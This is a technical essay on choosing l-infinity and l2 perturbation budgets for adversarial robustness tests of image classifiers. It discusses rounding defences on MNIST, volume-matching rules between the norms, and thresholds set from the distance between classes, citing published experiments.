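For images in which every pixel is 0 or 1, the ink argument becomes the half-step rule with a step of 1. If every pixel changes by less than 0.5, every 0 stays below 0.5 and every 1 stays above it, so rounding at 0.5 restores the original image exactly. On these images, the robust accuracy of a classifier that rounds its input therefore equals its ordinary accuracy at every l-infinity budget below 0.5.

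The proof works because the l-infinity distance between any two different binary images is exactly 1. Therefore, no image can be less than 0.5 away from both. But the distance doesn't depend on what the images show, so two 3s that differ in one unimportant pixel are as far apart as a 3 and an 8.

As with 8-bit files, rounding protects much less against perturbations with an l2 limit. It is certain to undo them only if their l2 norm is below 0.5. An l2 limit of 3.96, for example, is less than half the l2 norm of 8.4 that a perturbation can reach under an l-infinity limit of 0.3. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 3.96 that is spread evenly over all 784 pixels changes each one by 0.14, and rounding restores the digit. If it is concentrated on fewer pixels, it can push 62 of them to the rounding point (62 × 0.5² = 15.5, and 3.96² = 15.7) or flip 15 completely.

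Rounding can even make an l2 perturbation larger. If those 62 pixels move slightly past 0.5, rounding changes each one fully and roughly doubles the perturbation's l2 norm, to √62, or about 7.9. A large l-infinity threshold that depends on rounding therefore does not justify a large l2 threshold.

### What remains for a person to read

The proof shows what a program can recover, but an image's true class depends on what people see in it. A perturbation of 0.499 can darken all the ink from 1 to 0.501 and brighten all the paper from 0 to 0.499. Rounding then restores the digit perfectly, but a person would see a plain grey square.

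An l-infinity budget of ε allows a perturbation to darken ink from 1 to 1 − ε and brighten paper from 0 to ε, which shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 1 − 2ε. This difference is 0.8 at a budget of 0.1, 0.5 at 0.25 and 0.4 at 0.3. A light grey digit on a darker grey background with a difference of 0.4 is probably still easy to read.

A perturbation can do more harm than fading the whole digit evenly. With a threshold of 0.3, it can leave most of the background black, add a faint false stroke by raising a line of pixels to 0.3, and dim a real stroke to 0.7. The real stroke is still more than twice as bright as the false one. Whether a reader treats the false stroke as part of the digit depends on its shape and surroundings. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that people sometimes give a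 digit a different label after a change of no more than 0.3.

An l-infinity perturbation of size 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey image, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. A classifier can give that image only one label, so if the ten digits are equally common, its robust accuracy at 0.5 cannot exceed 10%. The same reasoning applies to photographs, so no l-infinity threshold above 0.5 can be correct for any set of images with more than one class. The correct threshold for digits must be below 0.5, because people need some contrast to read them, but the rounding proof doesn't show how far below.

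Rounding can also erase marks that people count as ink. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a digit classifier that is highly robust in l-infinity because it rounds its input at 0.5. They show two images that people label differently but that become identical after rounding. This can happen when someone draws an extra stroke with a brightness of 0.45 on a black background. A person can see the stroke, but rounding deletes it, so the classifier keeps its old answer when it should change it. The new image is therefore an invariance-based adversarial example.

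### Real digits have grey edges

MNIST strokes have grey edges, so the exact proof does not apply to real digits. Rounding gives the same result before and after a perturbation if every pixel moves by less than its distance from 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, a perturbation can move any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across the rounding point. With a budget of 0.1, it can do this only to pixels between 0.4 and 0.6.

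*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposes a defence that simplifies an image, compares the classifier's outputs for the original and simplified versions, and flags the image as adversarial if the outputs differ too much. One simplification tested on MNIST was rounding each pixel to 0 or 1, with a cutoff at 0.5. This lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%, so the grey values contributed very little to its accuracy.

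They then took 100 digits that the classifier had labelled correctly, attacked them, and measured how many it still labelled correctly with and without rounding. The attacks did not take the rounding into account. One of them limits the l0 norm, the number of pixels that change. For the three attacks by Carlini and Wagner, the table gives results for the version that tries to turn each digit into the next one, such as a 3 into a 4.

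| Attack | Norm limited | Average l-infinity size | Average l2 size | Correct without rounding | Correct with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | l-infinity | 0.302 | 5.9 | 54% | 92% |
| Basic iterative method | l-infinity | 0.302 | 4.8 | 9% | 87% |
| Carlini and Wagner | l-infinity | 0.251 | 4.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner | l2 | 0.656 | 2.9 | 0% | 83% |
| Carlini and Wagner | l0 | 0.996 | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

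Rounding repaired fewer images from the l2 attack than from Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack, even though the l2 attack made the smallest changes in l2. When the l2 attack targeted the digit with the lowest predicted probability, rounding repaired only 66% of the images. The l0 attack changed about 37 pixels on average, some by nearly the full range, and rounding repaired none of its images. These results fit the arithmetic above, because rounding can undo small changes to many pixels but not large changes to a few.

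Xu and colleagues do not recommend rounding as a defence on its own. They point out that an attacker who knows about it can submit an image in which every pixel is 0.49 or 0.51. People see uniform grey, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Such an attacker can also concentrate on the grey edges of a real digit, which the attacks in the table were not designed to do.

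### Why rounding helps digits more than photographs

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested pixel discretisation against attacks designed for it. Pixel discretisation replaces each pixel with the nearest value from a short list, and rounding to black or white is the simplest case. Small changes to a pixel usually leave its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to attacks that follow it. Chen and colleagues therefore used an attack that applies the real rounding when it computes the classifier's output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth curve when it computes the gradient.

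On MNIST, with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, an ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0%. Rounding each pixel to two levels before passing the image to the same network raised robust accuracy to 75.39%, and lowered accuracy on unchanged digits only from 99.17% to 98.76%. The attacks that still succeeded must have pushed some pixels across the rounding point, since otherwise the network would have received the same rounded image as before.

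Chen and colleagues counted the pixels that an attacker could push across this point. The median digit had 47 such pixels out of 784. Each can end up black or white, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, possible rounded images.

When there are fewer possibilities, a program can check them all. If a classifier labels every possible rounded image correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. Chen and colleagues used this method to prove that their classifier was robust on 96.43% of the test digits at a budget of 0.1, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method they cite. The proven share fell to 69.01% at 0.15 and 4.31% at 0.3, almost entirely because more digits had too many possibilities to check. At 0.3, 95.67% of the digits had more than 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The claim that rounding makes digit classifiers robust is therefore supported by proof at 0.1, but at 0.3 it depends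 on attacks failing.

Chen and colleagues also analyse idealised images for which rounding is guaranteed to work. Each pixel starts at one of several true levels, at least Γ apart, and then moves by at most Γ/8. A program estimates the levels from the training images, with an error of less than Γ/16. A perturbation of less than 5Γ/16 then cannot move a pixel to the halfway point between two levels, because 1/8 + 1/16 + 5/16 = 1/2. If the levels are 0 and 1, this covers perturbations of up to about 0.31. MNIST fails these conditions only because its grey edge pixels are more than 0.125 from both black and white.

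Photographs are much further from the ideal. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clearly separated clusters among them. A short list of colours loses information that the classifier needs, while a long list contains colours so close together that a small perturbation can replace one with another. They illustrate this with one-pixel images. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into many narrow intervals that belong alternately to two classes. With fewer levels than intervals, images of both classes end up at the same level, and with as many levels as intervals, the levels are so close that an attacker can easily move an image from one to the next.

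The protection weakens quickly, as Xu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. They rounded each colour value to one of 16 levels, so half a step was 0.033. The largest change that Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack made to an image averaged 0.012, but the classifier labelled only 69% of the attacked images correctly after rounding. If the original values are spread evenly between the levels, a change of 0.012 can move 36% of them across a rounding point. Rounding therefore protects an image only if the steps are large and few pixel values lie near the rounding points.

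Chen and colleagues compared rounding pixel values to two levels across datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, with the same number of classes and images. The figures below are for ordinary networks that were not trained on rounded images.

| Dataset | l-infinity budget | Accuracy without rounding | Accuracy with rounding | Robust accuracy without rounding | Robust accuracy with rounding |
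|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.17% | 98.76% | 0% | 75.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 91.18% | 77.18% | 0% | 38.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 95.01% | 38.30% | 4.20% | 18.05% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 94.50% | 50.80% | 27.50% | 24.40% |

Rounding the digit images reduced accuracy by almost nothing and produced the largest gain in robustness, even though their attack threshold was by far the largest. The ImageNet figures are hard to compare with the others because the ImageNet attack took only one step.

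Rounding helped a little on photographs. When Chen and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on images rounded to two levels, its ordinary accuracy recovered to 80.38%, still about 15 percentage points lower than without rounding, and its robust accuracy reached 46.44% at a budget of 2/255. For a network already trained to resist perturbations, rounding to two levels without retraining reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 from 45.50% to 34.30%.

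### Robustness that comes from the dataset

These results affect how we should interpret the best-known successes on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered to raise the network's loss as much as possible within a threshold. Their attack was the basic iterative method, run from random starting points. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best MNIST network was more than 89% accurate and their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate. Chen and colleagues measured similar accuracies for adversarially trained networks, 92.72% on MNIST at 0.3 and 45.50% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The MNIST networks were about twice as accurate as the CIFAR-10 networks, even though the perturbations were nearly ten times as large.

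It would be tempting to conclude that adversarial training had nearly solved the problem for simple images and only needed to be scaled up. But much of the difference may come from the pixels. Rounding alone gives an ordinary digit network a robust accuracy of 75%, and a network can learn something very similar to rounding. Suppose its first layer computes, for each pixel value v,

(max(0, v − 0.3) − max(0, v − 0.7)) / 0.4.

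A layer can threshold each pixel with only two rectified linear units, mapping every value up to 0.3 to 0 and every value from 0.7 upwards to 1. On a binary image, this layer removes every l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.3. Training with a budget of 0.3 favours such a solution.

The same layer can make a network more vulnerable in other norms. It multiplies any change between 0.3 and 0.7 by 2.5, so a perturbation concentrated on a few pixels can have more effect than it would without the layer. This is one way a digit network trained in l-infinity can remain weak in l2. On a photograph, the layer would erase all differences among dark shades and among light ones.

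Fashion-MNIST has the same image format as MNIST, so comparing the two gives a rough test of how much the dataset matters. With adversarial training, Chen and colleagues obtained a robust accuracy of 71.53% on clothing at a budget of 0.1, about 21 points below the result for digits at three times that budget. Rounding without retraining also lowered the ordinary clothing classifier's accuracy by 14 points, compared with 0.4 for digits, which suggests that the clothing classifier relied on shades of grey. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pixel values, though, because even unaltered pieces of clothing are harder to tell apart than digits.

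If the digits keep their true classes, high robust accuracy on MNIST at a threshold of 0.3 still shows that a classifier can ignore changes that leave ink distinguishable from paper. But it is weak evidence that the same training method will work on images whose shades carry information. Jacobsen and colleagues also consider MNIST a poor dataset for studying defences in general, partly because its features are "quasi-binary".

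### Grey images and scanned ballots

A greyscale image is not necessarily near-binary. TissueMNIST contains microscope images of human kidney cells in the same format as MNIST, 28 × 28 pixels with one grey value each. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses an l-infinity budget of 3/255 for this dataset, or about 0.012, which is roughly a twenty-fifth of the usual budget for digits. The small budget is meant to keep the perturbations imperceptible and to avoid accidentally changing an image's true label.

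Teymourian and colleagues kept the customary 8/255 for their other datasets, all in colour, including PathMNIST, which contains 28 × 28 images of colorectal tissue. They do not report measuring either budget against human labels, but the ink argument gives no reason to use 0.3 on PathMNIST, because the pixel values in a tissue image are not clustered near two levels, so rounding could not restore them.

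Scanned ballots are closer to digits than to natural images. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The images are greyscale and measure 40 × 50 pixels. Six US election-security experts looked at printed examples with perturbations of different sizes and, by majority vote, chose 16/255 (about 0.063) in l-infinity and 2 in l2 as the sizes they considered imperceptible.

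The l-infinity figure is about a fifth of the usual budget for digits and an eighth of the 0.5 that rounding could undo on a perfectly binary image. The l2 budget is less restrictive for individual pixels, allowing a perturbation to flip four completely or move sixteen to halfway between black and white.

The experts judged only whether they could see the perturbation, so a threshold for preserving the true class could be much larger. It would also have to account for faint marks, because the dataset includes the small marks voters leave when they rest a pen on the paper, as well as ticks, crosses and scribbles. Kamal and colleagues consider these marks essential to the task, and rounding at 0.5 could delete a light mark that an election official would want to examine.

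## How to compare an l2 threshold with an l-infinity threshold

Near-binary pixels are a reason to prefer the l-infinity norm to l2 for digits. To test that preference, we have to decide which l2 and l-infinity thresholds to compare, because either norm looks safe if its threshold is small enough.

### Three perturbations of the same l2 size

Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at UC Berkeley, showed three perturbations of a digit, each with an l2 norm of 3.96. The first changes the digit's true class. The second is random noise that leaves the class unchanged. The third turns the digit into an image that no longer shows any digit, labeled "rubbish class" on the slide.

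A single class change is enough to rule out a threshold, so an l2 threshold of 3.96 is too large. The three results differ so much because a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 4 can flip 16 pixels or change all 784 by one seventh of the pixel range. Sixteen well-placed white pixels can add a stroke to a digit, while a change of one seventh everywhere looks like faint noise.

The slide adds that 3.96 is small: "We typically use 7!" It does not explain the 7, but 7 equals 0.25 × 28, the l2 norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 as their l-infinity threshold on digits in 2014.

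Fawzi and colleagues describe the rest of the argument from an earlier version of the talk. An l2 region of radius 3.96 contains both a natural 3 and a natural 7. Goodfellow spread this l2 size evenly over the pixels and used the result, 3.96/28 or 0.1414, as an l-infinity threshold. With that threshold, the earlier attempts to change the class failed. He concluded that the l-infinity norm is the better choice because it essentially prevents class changes.

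The claim about 0.1414 is easy to believe, because a perturbation of that size on a fully black-and-white digit leaves a difference of at least 0.72 between ink and paper. The comparison with l2 is doubtful.

### A cube inside a ball

Fawzi and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair to l2. An l-infinity threshold of η lets each of an image's d values change by up to η, so the allowed images form a d-dimensional cube around the original, with sides of length 2η. An l2 threshold gives a ball. The corners of the cube, where every value has changed by the full η, are at an l2 distance of η√d from the centre. Goodfellow's ball has exactly this radius, so it contains the whole cube. Any class change in the cube would therefore also be in the ball, so the comparison could not have favoured l2.

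It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that l2 is the safer norm. The l2 ball of radius 0.1 lies entirely inside the l-infinity cube with threshold 0.1, so if the l-infinity threshold is correct, the l2 threshold must be correct too. Someone who compared the two would therefore find class changes only in the cube, if anywhere.

Fawzi and colleagues add that the cube takes up a tiny part of the ball's volume. A cube whose corners touch the ball fills about a fifth of it for a four-pixel image, and about 10⁻²⁴⁵ of it for an image of a digit. The ball contains so many more images than the cube that some of them very likely show another digit.

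### Matching the volumes

They propose comparing a cube and a ball of equal volume instead. The cube's volume is (2η)^d. For the ball, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the standard formula. With ρ for the ball's radius, it is

volume of the ball = π^(d/2) ρ^d / Γ(1 + d/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which for an even d makes the denominator the factorial of d/2. Setting the two volumes equal and taking the d-th root gives

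ρ = (2η/√π) × Γ(1 + d/2)^(1/d).

By Stirling's approximation for factorials, the last factor approaches √(d/(2e)) as d grows. The radius is therefore

ρ ≈ c η√d, with c = √(2/(eπ)) ≈ 0.48.

Fawzi and colleagues state this constant without the derivation. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) derives it in the same way. The approximation is already good for small images, where the exact value of c is 0.486 for a digit and 0.485 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

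An l2 ball of radius 3.96 around a digit therefore has the same volume as a cube with η = 0.29, which Fawzi and colleagues round to 0.3. This is twice the l-infinity threshold in Goodfellow's comparison and close to the customary threshold for MNIST. A cube with η = 0.25 has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.4, which is less than half the radius of 7 on the slide.

Even after this correction, Fawzi and colleagues think l-infinity is probably the better norm for digits. They think a limit of 0.3 might still prevent class changes because the images are essentially binary. They report no test with human readers, and Jacobsen and colleagues later found digits that people relabel after changes of at most 0.3. So the l-infinity cube is not completely safe at this size either, although that does not make the l2 ball safer.

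### Sports balls drawn in pale grey

The preference for l-infinity does not hold for every kind of image. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of distinguishing sports balls. Their drawings of a basketball and a soccer ball contain only black pixels (0), white pixels (1) and pale grey pixels (around 0.9). A third drawing shows an umbrella, which belongs to neither class. Any two of the drawings differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel, so the black pixels must be in the same places, and a viewer can identify the object only from the pattern of white and pale grey.

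An l-infinity threshold of 0.11 is too large for these drawings, since it allows a perturbation to turn the basketball into the soccer ball or the umbrella. The l2 ball of equal volume has a radius of 0.0532√d, so the root mean square of the changes must stay below 0.0532. Both other drawings lie outside this l2 ball.

This works only because the drawings differ in many places. If a share p of the pixels differ by 0.1 and the rest are identical, the root mean square difference is 0.1√p, which exceeds 0.0532 when p is more than 28%. Two drawings that differed only in a small pale logo covering 5% of the picture would have a root mean square difference of 0.022, and both the l-infinity cube and the matched l2 ball would allow the change.

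More generally, suppose the smallest class change moves a share p of the values by an amount a each. The largest cube that excludes this change has η just below a. The l2 ball of the same volume has a radius of about 0.48a√d, while the class change is at a distance of a√(pd). If √p is greater than 0.48, or p greater than about 23%, the class change lies outside the ball, and an l2 threshold can cover a larger volume than an l-infinity threshold without reaching the other class.

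Digits are at the other extreme. If the class change on Goodfellow's slide flips pixels completely, it affects about 16 of the 784, or 2%. The largest l2 ball that excludes it has a much smaller volume than the largest cube that does. (A cube with η just below 1 would of course be far too large for other reasons, since every image can become uniform grey at 0.5. But even the cube at 0.3 has a larger volume than the ball at 3.96.)

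The disagreement about norms therefore comes partly from differences between images. The l-infinity norm is more suitable when changing an image's class takes large changes to a few pixels, and l2 is more suitable when it takes small changes to many pixels. Fawzi and colleagues say that their example does not show l2 to be better in general and that the right norm depends strongly on the application.

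### Equal volumes contain different images

The 23% figure depends on volume being the right thing to match. We can test this by asking which images the two sets contain.

A point picked at random from the cube changes each value by an amount spread evenly between −η and η, so the average squared change is η²/3. The perturbation's l2 norm is therefore close to η√(d/3), or about 0.58η√d. The matched ball has a radius of only 0.48η√d, so a typical point of the cube lies outside it. Random points rarely fall inside the ball, because the sum of so many squares varies little. For a digit, the ball's squared radius is about nine standard deviations below the average of that sum.

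A typical point of the ball is also outside the cube. Almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. For a digit, a ball with a 1% smaller radius has only 0.99^784, or about 0.04%, of the volume. The values of a random point near the surface are almost normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.48η, so about 4% of them exceed η in absolute value. That is about 31 pixels in a digit and about 120 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a single one is enough to put the image outside the cube.

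Araujo and colleagues prove in general that the fraction of volume shared by a cube and a ball of equal volume tends to zero as d grows. By the bound in their proof, this fraction is less than a thousandth for digits and less than a trillionth for CIFAR-10. Matching volumes therefore gives two sets of equal size with almost no images in common.

A small change in the radius also changes the volume enormously. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) trains digit classifiers with guaranteed robustness and chooses l2 budgets by matching volumes, using the simpler formula ρ = η√(d/π), which it describes as an overapproximation within a constant factor. For a digit, this radius is only about 16% too large (at η = 0.1, it is 1.58, while the exact formula gives 1.36), but the ball has about 10⁵⁰ times the volume of the cube. A 16% difference in an l2 threshold is modest in practice, so an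 enormous ratio of volumes, such as the one in the objection to Goodfellow's comparison, is weak evidence that two thresholds are far apart.

### Where attacks end up

Robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed perturbation, and attacks do not search the allowed set evenly. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) notes that strong attacks nearly always produce perturbations as large as the threshold allows. Choosing the l2 and l-infinity thresholds so that the allowed sets have equal volume would be natural if perturbations were drawn at random. The same paper studies a question of this kind, since it looks at the set of allowed perturbations that succeed and not only at whether one exists.

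Araujo and colleagues measured the l2 norm of l-infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10, using budgets of equal volume, about 0.031 in l-infinity and 0.83 in l2. Their attack was projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps along the gradient and returns to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The l-infinity perturbations had an average l2 norm of 1.40 on an undefended network and 1.64 on a network trained against l2 attacks. These are 81% and 95% of the largest l2 norm the l-infinity budget allows, which is 1.72, at a corner of the cube. They are also about 1.7 and 2.0 times the matched l2 budget.

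The l2 attack went beyond the cube on the undefended network, where its largest change to any value averaged 0.075, more than twice the l-infinity limit. On a network trained against l-infinity attacks, that average rose to 0.20, while the l2 norm stayed at 0.83. The attack had concentrated its budget on fewer values, where the training offered less protection.

The theorem is about points spread evenly through the two sets, as Araujo and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't directly explain these results, though they look consistent with it. Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation don't spread points evenly. When Araujo and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack on an undefended network, most of the adversarial examples were inside both the cube and the ball, because very small perturbations are enough to fool such a network. After l-infinity training, most were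 outside the cube, at about the same l2 distance as before.

*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) gives more direct evidence that volume is a poor guide to where adversarial examples lie. It compared attacks limited in l1, the sum of the absolute changes, with attacks limited in l-infinity. At the budgets it used, most of the l1 region's volume was inside the l-infinity region, but none of the adversarial examples found by the l1 attacks were. For l2 and l-infinity, the result depended on the dataset. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the adversarial examples found by the l2 attacks were inside the l-infinity region.

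### Other rules for matching budgets

If l2 and l-infinity tests are meant to be equally severe, we could instead match the damage they do. For a linear score with weights w, the largest possible shifts under the two budgets, η‖w‖₁ and ρ‖w‖₂, are equal when

ρ = η × ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that this conversion is exact for a linear classifier. The classifier gets the same share of images wrong at any budget in one norm as at the converted budget in the other.

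The conversion depends on the classifier. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and √d if all the weights have the same size. With random weights drawn from a bell curve, it is about √(2/π) × √d, or 0.80√d. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) gives the same constant, √(2/π), for the ratio of l2 to l-infinity distances from a flat boundary. Its method for measuring the boundary between classes needs l2 distances, but the fast gradient sign method, which gives l-infinity distances, takes less computation. If the ratio is constant, the l-infinity results differ from the l2 results only by a fixed factor.

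That is a good reason to convert distances for one classifier, but it cannot justify a threshold, because a threshold must not depend on the classifier. It would also be odd to give two classifiers different l2 budgets for the same l-infinity budget in a test meant to compare them.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a rule that needs only the size of the image. For a test in the l_p norm, they set

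ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p),

where ε_∞ is a constant that does not depend on d. For p = 2, this is ρ = η√d, the ball that touches the corners of the cube and the same conversion as Goodfellow's. Their first reason is that if each value changes by a similar amount, the l_p norm of the perturbation grows like d^(1/p), so the rule keeps the typical change per pixel constant.

Their second reason uses the signal-to-noise ratio ‖x‖₂/‖r‖₂, where x is the image and r is the perturbation. If this ratio may not fall below a given limit, the l2 norm of the perturbation can be at most a fixed fraction of ‖x‖₂. An l-infinity threshold of η allows perturbations with an l2 norm of up to η√d, reached at the corners of the cube, so η√d must stay within the same bound. The l2 threshold is therefore again √d times the l-infinity threshold. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that budgets chosen this way could correspond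 to a constant threshold of human perception, but they leave the search for a norm that faithfully reflects perception to others.

This is a better defence of Goodfellow's conversion than the one in the dispute over volumes. l-infinity attacks end up close to the corners of the cube, so under the conversion, l2 and l-infinity attacks produce perturbations of roughly equal l2 size. We still can't use the conversion to decide which norm blocks class changes better, because it puts the cube inside the ball, so the cube can't allow a class change that the ball blocks.

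Another way to compare the thresholds is to show people perturbations in both norms and take the largest in each that they cannot see. The two sizes that election experts chose for printed ballots give ρ = 0.71η√d. Six people's judgments of ballots are little evidence about photographs, and the ratio could be quite different for other images. Araujo and colleagues describe their thresholds for CIFAR-10, 0.03 in l-infinity and 0.8 in l2, both as giving equal volumes and as the largest values, chosen empirically, that avoid visible perturbations, but they give no measurement for the second claim.

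### The rules applied to CIFAR-10

The table converts the usual l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, into l2 under each rule. The last column converts the usual l2 budget, 0.5, into l-infinity.

| What the rule holds constant | Matching l2 budget for η | l2 match for 8/255 | l-infinity match for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself (the ball lies inside the cube) | η | 0.031 | 127.5/255 |
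| Volume | 0.48η√d | 0.84 | 4.7/255 |
| The l2 size of a random point in the cube | 0.58η√d | 1.00 | 4.0/255 |
| Visibility, with the ratio found for ballots | 0.71η√d | 1.24 | 3.2/255 |
| The shift in a linear score with random weights | 0.80η√d | 1.39 | 2.9/255 |
| The largest l2 size (the cube lies inside the ball) | η√d | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |

Every rule except the first, which hardly anyone would use to compare tests, matches 8/255 to an l2 budget 1.7 to 3.5 times the customary 0.5. If a method has higher robust accuracy in l2 than in l-infinity at the customary budgets, the l2 test may simply have been easier.

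An l2 threshold of 0.5 and an l-infinity threshold of 8/255 allow the same shift in a linear score when ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ equals the ratio of the thresholds, about 15.9. The two customary tests are therefore equally hard for a classifier that puts equal weight on 254 of the 3,072 values and ignores the others. The l-infinity test is harder for a classifier that spreads its weights more widely, and the l2 test is harder for one that relies on fewer values.

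None of these rules seems to be the source of the 0.5. Risse and colleagues write that they know of no reasons in the literature for its customary thresholds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* advises researchers to keep the budget fixed across studies so that they can compare attacks and defences, and says the exact value is less important because perturbations below a certain size are mostly invisible. This advice is reasonable for comparing two classifiers in one norm, but it doesn't help with comparing results between norms.

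One near match may be a coincidence. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* converts 2/255 on CIFAR-10 into an l2 budget of 36/255. Its formula gives that result if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. But each pixel has three colour values, and with d = 3,072 the result would be about 63/255. If we use d = 1,024 in the exact volume formula, 8/255 becomes 0.49.

The choice of rule also affects which norm is better for the sports balls. With volume matching, l2 was better at excluding a class change if more than 23% of the values had to move. Matching the l2 size of a random point in the cube raises this cutoff to 33%, and matching the shift in a random linear score raises it to 64%. With the rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, l2 can never be better, even if every value has to move.

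### Changing the number of pixels

Researchers also need to convert an l2 budget when images of the same kind differ in size. Under the rule ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p), an l2 budget grows in proportion to √d, while an l-infinity budget stays the same. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 photograph, so an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet.

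Scaling the l2 threshold in proportion to √d, where d is the number of values in the image, makes sense if the larger image shows the same scene. If each pixel of a perturbed 32 × 32 photograph becomes a block of 7 × 7 identical pixels, the picture and the perturbation look the same as before, and the largest change to any value is the same. The l2 norms of the perturbation and the photograph both become seven times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant. Similarly, when Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of digits to 200 × 200 pixels, the l2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier grew almost in proportion to √d.

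The rule fails if the additional pixels show more of the surroundings. Placing a digit in the middle of a black canvas of 56 × 56 pixels quadruples the number of values in the image, so the rule doubles the l2 threshold from 2 to 4. But turning this 3 into a 7 still takes the same pixels and the same l2 perturbation of 3.96, which the new threshold allows, so the threshold should have stayed at 2.

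Volume matching contains the same factor of √d and has the same problem. Suppose the drawings of the basketball and the soccer ball differ by 0.1 in 40% of their pixels. The root mean square difference is 0.063, so the matched l2 ball, whose limit is 0.0532, excludes the class change. If we put both drawings on a white canvas twice as wide and twice as high, only 10% of the pixels differ. The root mean square difference falls to 0.032, and the matched l2 ball now allows the class change. The comparison no longer favours l2, although we only widened the margin around the drawings.

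## Setting the threshold from the distance between classes

A conversion rule turns a threshold in one norm into a threshold in another, but the first threshold has to be correct. One proposal is to set it using the distances between images of different classes in the dataset. A perturbation much smaller than the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class should leave the image's true class unchanged.

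### A tenth of the average distance

Fawzi and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. For each of m training images xᵢ, they found the nearest training image xⱼ of the other class and took the l2 distance between the two. The average of these distances is

κ = (1/m) × Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂,

and the threshold is η = κ/10. They give no derivation for the factor of 10. They assume that a perturbation one order of magnitude smaller than κ leaves the true class as it was.

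The measured κ was 0.72 for telling 4s from 5s in 2,000 MNIST training images, each shifted by a small random amount. It was 0.39 for telling airplanes from automobiles in 1,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. The thresholds, a tenth of κ, are therefore 0.072 and 0.039.

These numbers are much smaller than the usual l2 budgets because Fawzi and colleagues first rescaled every image to an l2 norm of 1. We can convert them to the usual scale by multiplying by the norm of the original image. A digit with as much ink as 100 fully white pixels has a norm of 10, so its threshold is 0.72. A photograph in which every value is 0.5 has a norm of 27.7, so its threshold is 1.08, about twice the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10.

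The rescaling can also change which pair of classes looks further apart. On the ordinary scale, κ would be 7.2 for such digits and 10.8 for such photographs. Much of a photograph's norm comes from its overall brightness, which any two photographs partly share, while two digits on black backgrounds share only the ink that overlaps. The lower κ for photographs is therefore weak evidence that airplanes and automobiles are closer than 4s and 5s.

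### How the factor of 10 decides the verdict

Fawzi and colleagues compared κ with the average minimal perturbation of five support vector machines: a linear one, two that use polynomials of degree 2 and 3, and two that use a radial basis function (RBF) to compare an image with stored training images. The RBF classifier with the narrower width is more flexible. The table also gives κ divided by each average. A classifier fails at the threshold κ/k if this ratio is at least k, so readers can use the ratios to check any value of k.

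| Classifier | Digits: average minimal perturbation | Digits: ratio | Photographs: average minimal perturbation | Photographs: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 9.0 | 0.04 | 9.8 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.03 | 13.0 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.24 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 9.8 |
| RBF, wide | 0.16 | 4.5 | 0.04 | 9.8 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.32 | 2.3 | 0.06 | 6.5 |

At κ/10, only one of the ten classifiers clearly fails, the degree-2 polynomial on photographs. Three other photograph classifiers are too close to call, because their value of 0.04 is rounded and the threshold is 0.039. At κ/5 (0.144 for digits and 0.078 for photographs), all five photograph classifiers and the linear digit classifier fail. At κ/20 (0.036 for digits and about 0.02 for photographs), all ten pass.

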